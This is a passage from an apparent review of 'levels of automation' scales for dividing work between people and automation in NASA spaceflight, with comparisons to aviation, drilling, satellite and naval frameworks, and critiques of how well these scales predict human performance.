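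The 2003 scales partly address the complaint about responsibility, because they specify whose ranking prevails and who may stop an action. But a person can have authority over a decision without being responsible for its outcome. If a flight controller lets the computer's ranking stand at level 4 of the decide scale and the ranking proves wrong, the scale does not specify whether she should have overruled it.

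### When people and machines need each other

Johnson, Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and colleagues have a more basic objection in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. They argue that the many approaches to teamwork between people and machines, from fixed allocation to automation that adapts during use, all use levels as the criterion for assigning tasks. They would start instead from interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other to do the job.

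Coactive design uses an interdependence analysis, in which the designer lists the abilities a task requires, who has each one and who could help. The designer then works out what the parties must be able to see, predict and direct in each other's work. The result is a set of requirements for displays and commands rather than a numbered level.

Hart's prototype for postponing a Shuttle's final approach is a good test of the objection. It depended on a controller scoring the navigation, but an engineer could not tell from either the level FLOAAT recommended or the level Hart reached that the controller needed somewhere to enter the score. An interdependence analysis should find that need early.

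The NASA scales cover some kinds of dependence, such as approvals, vetoes and a person who shadows the computer. They are weaker on dependence between functions, because experts rate each function separately. An interdependence analysis, however, does not by itself determine who has the final say when the parties disagree. Ruscio and colleagues argue that engineers have to know what each party is doing and how the parties depend on each other before they can design an interface. Levels help with the first and interdependence analysis with the second, so a designer could reasonably use both.

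Dave Kaber, who wrote the special issue's opening paper, later reviewed the other contributions in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019). He summarises a related objection from Naikar, one of the contributors. She argues that levels describe which tasks people and software each do, but designers also need to know which tasks each could do, because they may have to swap jobs as conditions change. This is a fair criticism of the 2003 tool, although NASA's human-rating rules fill part of the gap.

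### Too little evidence from people who do the job

Choosing a level usually involves predicting how well people will work at it. Jamieson and Skraaning (2017), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that anyone has the data to make such predictions for complex work. In 1951 Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared what people and machines each do better, and recognised that designers would need a large research programme to measure human performance. In 1985 Price wrote that the data did not exist and "probably never will", and Jamieson and Skraaning think he has been right so far.

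The main attempt to pool the evidence is Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 analysis of 18 experiments. They found that more automation reduced workload and improved routine performance, but that people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. They compared those four with their own experiment, which used licensed nuclear plant operators.

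| Participants | Routine performance as automation increased | Awareness of the situation as automation increased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military personnel working outside their expertise | Worse | No clear change |
| Active-duty military personnel in a futuristic scenario | No clear change | No clear change |
| Air traffic controllers | No clear change | No clear change |
| Airline pilots | Better | No result given |
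| Nuclear plant operators | No clear change | Better |

Only the pilots' routine performance improved as the pooled analysis would predict. The nuclear operators' awareness changed in the opposite direction. These results come from rank correlations, which show whether two things rise together but not by how much, and Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method. Five experiments are also too few to show that the level makes no difference to professionals, but they do show that designers should not assume results from students apply to flight controllers.

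This objection applies less directly to the 2003 questionnaire than to a theory of human performance, because the questionnaire relies on experts' opinions about trust, cost and benefit. But those opinions include predictions about people, such as how much thinking the software would save them. Ruscio and colleagues warn that a high level of automation for carrying out actions can create a new task, supervising the computer. The questionnaire for decide functions has a question about the mental work that automation would save, but none specifically about the supervision it would add.

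Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to build prototypes, test them in realistic settings and draw design principles from the results. This suits spaceflight, where there may never be enough astronauts and flight controllers for a large statistical study.

### One number for a whole cockpit

Several airlines that had defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy dropped those rigid levels after some experience, according to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration cited by Jamieson and Skraaning. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that do not fit a single ranking. The airlines instead let pilots choose the right combination for the situation.

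Engineers automating oil drilling came to a similar view. At a workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger said that his technical group had reviewed levels of automation over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. He told Jamieson that the group considered it an abstraction not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation. This is only an anecdote, but the engineers had a practical reason to want a method that worked.

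NASA's function-specific scales already address much of this criticism. They would rate the automatic throttle separately from the autopilot, and rate observing, orienting, deciding and acting separately within each. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this reply. They accept that researchers could use several hierarchies, divided by stage of work or by function, but warn that the result may only describe many unique cases, without general predictions to help designers.

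That would be a serious loss for a scientist looking for a theory, but it matters less to an engineer writing a requirement for one function of one spacecraft. The more awkward problem for NASA is that the airlines' difficulty can recur within a single function. For example, Orion's controls for a single burn span several levels of the act scale.

### The case for keeping levels

Kaber accepts that experiments on levels have given conflicting results. Jamieson and Skraaning say he still defends levels because they are handy and because researchers have nothing better to offer designers. They reply that predictions that are still unreliable after 65 years are not very handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust them in safety-critical work.

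How far this counts against NASA depends on what engineers use the levels for. The critics are right that engineers can't tell from the number whether a flight controller will make fewer mistakes at level 3 or level 4. But engineers don't need performance data to specify whose ranking takes priority. Without such wording, a requirement can be vague, as was Orion's early requirement that "the CEV Systems" should decide. The case for NASA's scales as a vocabulary is therefore stronger than the case for the questionnaire that recommends a level.

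Sheridan would probably accept part of this distinction. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he notes that critics faulted the 1978 levels for giving no guidance on system design, which the levels were never meant to provide. The NASA team tried to provide that guidance with their questionnaire, so criticism of the guidance applies to their work even if not to Sheridan's.

Defenders also think researchers can improve the levels. Kaber wants more detailed descriptions of what each level implies for performance, workload and awareness, in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. Wickens, one of the creators of the four-stage model, argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying and elaborating the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will make the predictions more accurate, and their evidence so far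 supports that doubt.

By 2019 Kaber was recommending levels mainly for the start of a project, to identify feasible ways of dividing the work. He suggested coactive design for detailed design and prototype testing, and other methods once people were using the system. This more limited role for levels is consistent with NASA's 2005 study, which used them to write early requirements.

### Simulating who should decide

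Another way to allocate work is to simulate a mission and see which arrangement fails least often. Working at Georgia Tech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Alemany, Morse and Easter tried this for the Constellation programme in *Control Authority Network Analysis Applied to Lunar Outpost Deployment* (2007).

They first drew a tree of what could happen in each phase of the mission. Some branches depend on whether the equipment works, and others on whether somebody makes the right decision. The model then adds up all the ways of reaching each outcome:

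probability of an outcome = sum over all paths to it of (product of the event probabilities along the path)

Suppose a burn goes wrong once in 100 flights and the crew miss the error once in 250. The path where both happen has a probability of 1 in 25,000. If other paths also lead to the loss of the crew, the model adds their probabilities to this one.

To estimate the chance of a correct decision, the researchers split each decision into seven steps: sensing, summarising, analysing, deciding, confirming, commanding and executing. A person or a computer, in space or on the ground, could do most of these steps. The model allows for how fast each party processes information, how much data the radio link loses and how much time is available. They compared four arrangements:

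- **Ground crew:** the ground computer analyses the data, and people on the ground decide and send the command.
- **Flight crew:** the onboard computer analyses the data, and the astronauts decide.
- **No computer:** the astronauts report what they observe, people on the ground decide, and the astronauts carry out the decision.
- **Computer only:** the onboard computer proposes a decision, and the astronauts confirm it.

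Despite its name, "computer only" is close to level 3 of NASA's act scale, because a person still has to approve.

For the journey to the Moon, the ground-crew and no-computer arrangements did badly because sending data took time and lost information. Choosing the best arrangement for each decision gave a lower chance of losing the crew than using any one arrangement throughout. That result supports the NASA team's central idea of rating functions separately.

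The model also represents time, which the NASA scales leave out. In the model, an outpost crew that had not driven a remote rover for six months became much less reliable at it, partly because the model assumes that people forget skills they do not practise. Alemany and colleagues conclude that a crew should sometimes stay involved even where a computer would do better, so that the crew can take over later. Kaber describes a similar danger in cars, where drivers may lose the skill to handle moderate hazards before engineers can automate the response.

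Functions also compete for attention. The researchers simulated three decisions: checking a spacecraft's navigation after it left for the Moon, diagnosing a fault in spacewalk equipment and choosing a rover's path. The ground crew had a nearly 100 per cent chance of getting each one right when it arrived alone. When all three arrived together, the crew gave the navigation check all the attention it needed, and the chances of getting the other two right fell. Handing those two to backup decision-makers recovered much of the loss. An expert who rates one function at a time could easily give the same controller three jobs that she cannot do at once.

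However, the numbers in the model are mostly placeholders. Alemany and colleagues had so little data that they expressed time in arbitrary units and estimated how well people and computers would do relative to each other. They assumed that people handle incomplete information better than computers, then found that people did better in abnormal situations. They also give conflicting accounts of the journey to the Moon, first reporting that the flight-crew arrangement does better than the computer-only one and later implying the reverse. The model is useful for finding overloads and for seeing which assumptions matter, but it has the same shortage of data that concerns Jamieson and Skraaning.

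### Watching astronauts choose a landing site

Chua (2013) collected some of the missing data in her Georgia Tech doctoral thesis, *System Design Considerations for Human-Automation Function Allocation During Lunar Landing*, which concerns one task, choosing where to land on the Moon. She complains that many ways of allocating functions apply only when everything goes normally and give little guidance for a specific application.

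She ran three simulator experiments with people, one with NASA's Astronaut Office in Houston. She compared an arrangement like Apollo's with a moderate one in which the computer gave more help. She also varied the descent path, and in some runs participants received a warning about the lidar, a laser sensor that scans the ground for hazards. She scored the sites they chose, how close these were to a point of interest, fuel use and workload.

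She used the results to build a rule-based computer model that imitates how astronauts choose. In the Apollo-like arrangement, for example, the model can search either a whole area or a small part of that area. She checked the model against the experiments and 1,000 randomly generated landings. From this work, she proposed what the automation should do in normal and abnormal landings, what information the crew need and how to lay out the cockpit.

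This is much closer to what Jamieson and Skraaning want than a questionnaire is, because astronauts were doing a realistic version of the job. It also takes a lot of work. Studying one task took a doctorate, and the 2003 team had 137 functions to rate. A model that imitates astronauts well can show what they are likely to do with a given design, but not whether their choices are the best ones.

Chua's review of existing methods reproduces a "Level of Autonomy Assessment Scale", apparently NASA's, along with Fitts's list and two other sets of levels. Her own allocation for the landing task used a modified version of a ten-level scale by Endsley and Kaber, so she still relied on levels even though her study replaced the questionnaire.

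### Letting operators change the level

Designers can also leave part of the choice to the people doing the work. *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, by Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, describes software from Johnson Space Center that lets operators set the level for each step of a written procedure. The three settings are "manual", where a person does the step; "consent", where the software does it after a person approves; and "automated", where the software does it once certain conditions hold.

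An operator can set a level for a whole procedure, one step or a single instruction. An instruction without its own setting takes the setting of its step, and a step without one takes the setting of the procedure. The people who write the procedure can restrict the choice, for example because a flight rule requires human approval for an action or because the spacecraft has no sensor to confirm that a command worked.

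Each procedure contains instructions for both manual and automatic work, so NASA can certify both versions together. Operators can then switch between them without another costly certification.

The researchers tested the software with a detailed simulation of the Space Station's power system. When a switch tripped unexpectedly, a 16-step procedure diagnosed the fault and tried to close the switch again. The procedure worked both with every step manual and with eight of the 16 automated. The second run seemed quicker, mainly because nobody had to find the right display before checking a reading, but the researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

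They also wrote 16 procedures for Centaur, a humanoid robot that a supervisor controlled with a delay of 5 to 10 seconds. They had tested five of the procedures when they published. The software prompted the supervisor when it was time to act, for instance to give the robot's vision system a starting point for tracking an object. In this case the approach deals directly with interdependence, because the procedure describes what the person has to supply to the robot as well as who does each step.

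Writing the Station procedures showed that the documents often left out the conditions for starting a step or for judging that it had worked, because flight controllers learned them in training. Hart had the same problem with the margins that controllers allowed around written limits.

Schreckenghost and colleagues took their consent setting from level 5 of Sheridan's scale, which corresponds to level 3 of NASA's act scale. They still used levels but no longer expected designers to fix the level for the life of the vehicle. This adds a decision for operators, who must choose the settings before running a procedure and remember them while it runs. If a person refuses consent, the software stops the whole procedure, so a crew member who wants to do only one step by hand must set that step to manual beforehand.

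### What other space scales measure

Engineers have written several other rating scales for spacecraft, and a high score can mean something quite different on each.

| Scale | What it rates | Form | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOAAT | How people, computers, the ground and the spacecraft share one function | Eight levels of automation and five of autonomy | Writing requirements |
| Spacecraft Flight Operability Assessment Scale | How easy and cheap a design will be to operate | Ratings on six themes | Reviewing designs |
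| Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels | How mature the software is, and who finds it acceptable and understandable | Nine levels of readiness and nine of trust | Judging progress towards use in space |
| Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy | What a whole satellite can do for itself | Six levels, from 0 to 5 | Explaining satellites to non-specialists |

Crocker's *A Technique for the Assessment of Flight Operability Characteristics* describes the operability scale, which came from Mission Operations at Johnson Space Center. Like the 2003 questionnaire, the scale is modeled on the Cooper-Harper pilot rating. Its six themes are simplicity, margin, robustness, flexibility, situation awareness and control.

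Automation can improve or worsen these ratings. In the Space Station's early years, controllers sent hundreds of commands a day just to keep it in contact, because its computers could not select relay satellites well enough. More automation would have saved that work. But if engineers have to rebuild the flight software to change one limit, controllers may spend months or years working around the old value. A function could therefore reach level 7 on the NASA scales and still be a burden to operate. The 2003 questionnaire covers the cost of writing software in some detail, and an operability rating would be a useful addition because it would cover the years after delivery.

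In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) measure trust differently from the 2003 tool. They worked for a group set up by the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. On their trust scale, level 1 means the designer finds the system's planned performance acceptable. A tester must find its performance acceptable and understandable at level 3, an operator in a simulator at level 5, and an operator in real use at level 7. Level 9 requires the whole community of operators to accept and understand its performance in many conditions, including some known to cause errors.

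SMART's developers answered the 2003 questionnaire themselves, so their answers were closer to the bottom of this trust scale than to the operators' levels. NASA could use the 2022 scale to check whether the people who will rely on a function have seen enough of it, but not to decide how much to automate.

Keeping trust separate from readiness also helps reveal mistakes, such as overconfidence in immature software or distrust that may lead operators to leave useful, proven software switched off. However, the readiness definitions need some editing. Level 7 repeats a criterion from level 3 about early prototypes, even though level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards.

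In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Baker and Phillips (2025) want to explain satellites to lawmakers, officials and the public, so they modelled their six levels on those for cars and aircraft. They first proposed the levels for single satellites in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025). At level 0, the satellite can only put itself into a safe mode when something goes wrong. At level 3, it handles faults without approval and proposes plans for its mission. At level 5, it makes and carries out its own plans, reporting when asked.

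A satellite that repairs its own faults but never proposes a mission plan falls between Baker and Phillips's levels 2 and 3, a problem that NASA's scales mostly avoid. This gap matters little in a briefing for a lawmaker but would matter in a contract. The levels also leave out the crew, since they divide the work between the satellite and the ground.

They do add a separate six-level scale for ground software, where the humans are the control centre operators. A satellite that follows detailed commands could score 0 while the software commanding it scores 4. In FLOAAT, this arrangement would count as low autonomy and high automation.

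### The 2003 scales at sea

The most developed recent use of NASA's scales is the Dutch framework for uncrewed naval boats. Van Tuijn and colleagues chose these scales because they combine levels with the observe, orient, decide and act loop, which military planners already use. The researchers argue that most other sets of levels give little guidance on how people form decisions and revise them as a situation changes.

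For each level, they added a name, a picture of who leads and who supports, and a statement of whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. The pictures follow a guide from the European Defence Agency. The names are meant to let designers, engineers, commanders and policy-makers discuss a level without remembering what its number means.

| Level | Name | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
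| 1 | Human | Does everything |
| 2 | Operated | Does every step, with automation as a tool |
| 3 | Informed | Creates and assigns the tasks |
| 4 | Task delegation | Chooses among tasks that the automation proposes |
| 5 | Play delegation | Sets goals and limits, within which the automation picks a prepared plan |
| 6 | Goal delegation | Sets goals, for which the automation creates and starts tasks |
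| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | Sets the mission and can override an action once it has begun |
| 8 | Mission delegation | Sets the mission and has no further contact |

The names are easier to remember than the numbers, but they bring back part of a problem the 2003 team had removed. "Goal delegation" describes a whole team at work, so it is an odd label for how a computer filters sensor data. The label also encourages designers to put all four types of work at the same level, although the naval experts' preferences varied by step. "Veto" is misleading at level 7 because the person can intervene only after the action has started.

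Van Tuijn and colleagues turn combinations of levels into team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of who does what, what each party must be able to do and what may go wrong. Their framework uses these patterns instead of the 2003 questionnaire. In the mixed pattern, for instance, the operator must be able to interpret raw sensor data and know which parts of the work are automated, and the system must explain its interpretations. These requirements cover much of what Johnson and Bradshaw thought levels left out.

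The researchers also list the pattern's risks. Operators may lose track of who is in control when the boats can switch between waiting for approval and acting immediately, and they may rely too much on the system's early analysis. To reduce the confusion, the researchers propose a visible countdown before the system acts and a lock that prevents critical tasks from switching to fully automatic execution during a mission. They have not yet fully tested the mixed pattern.
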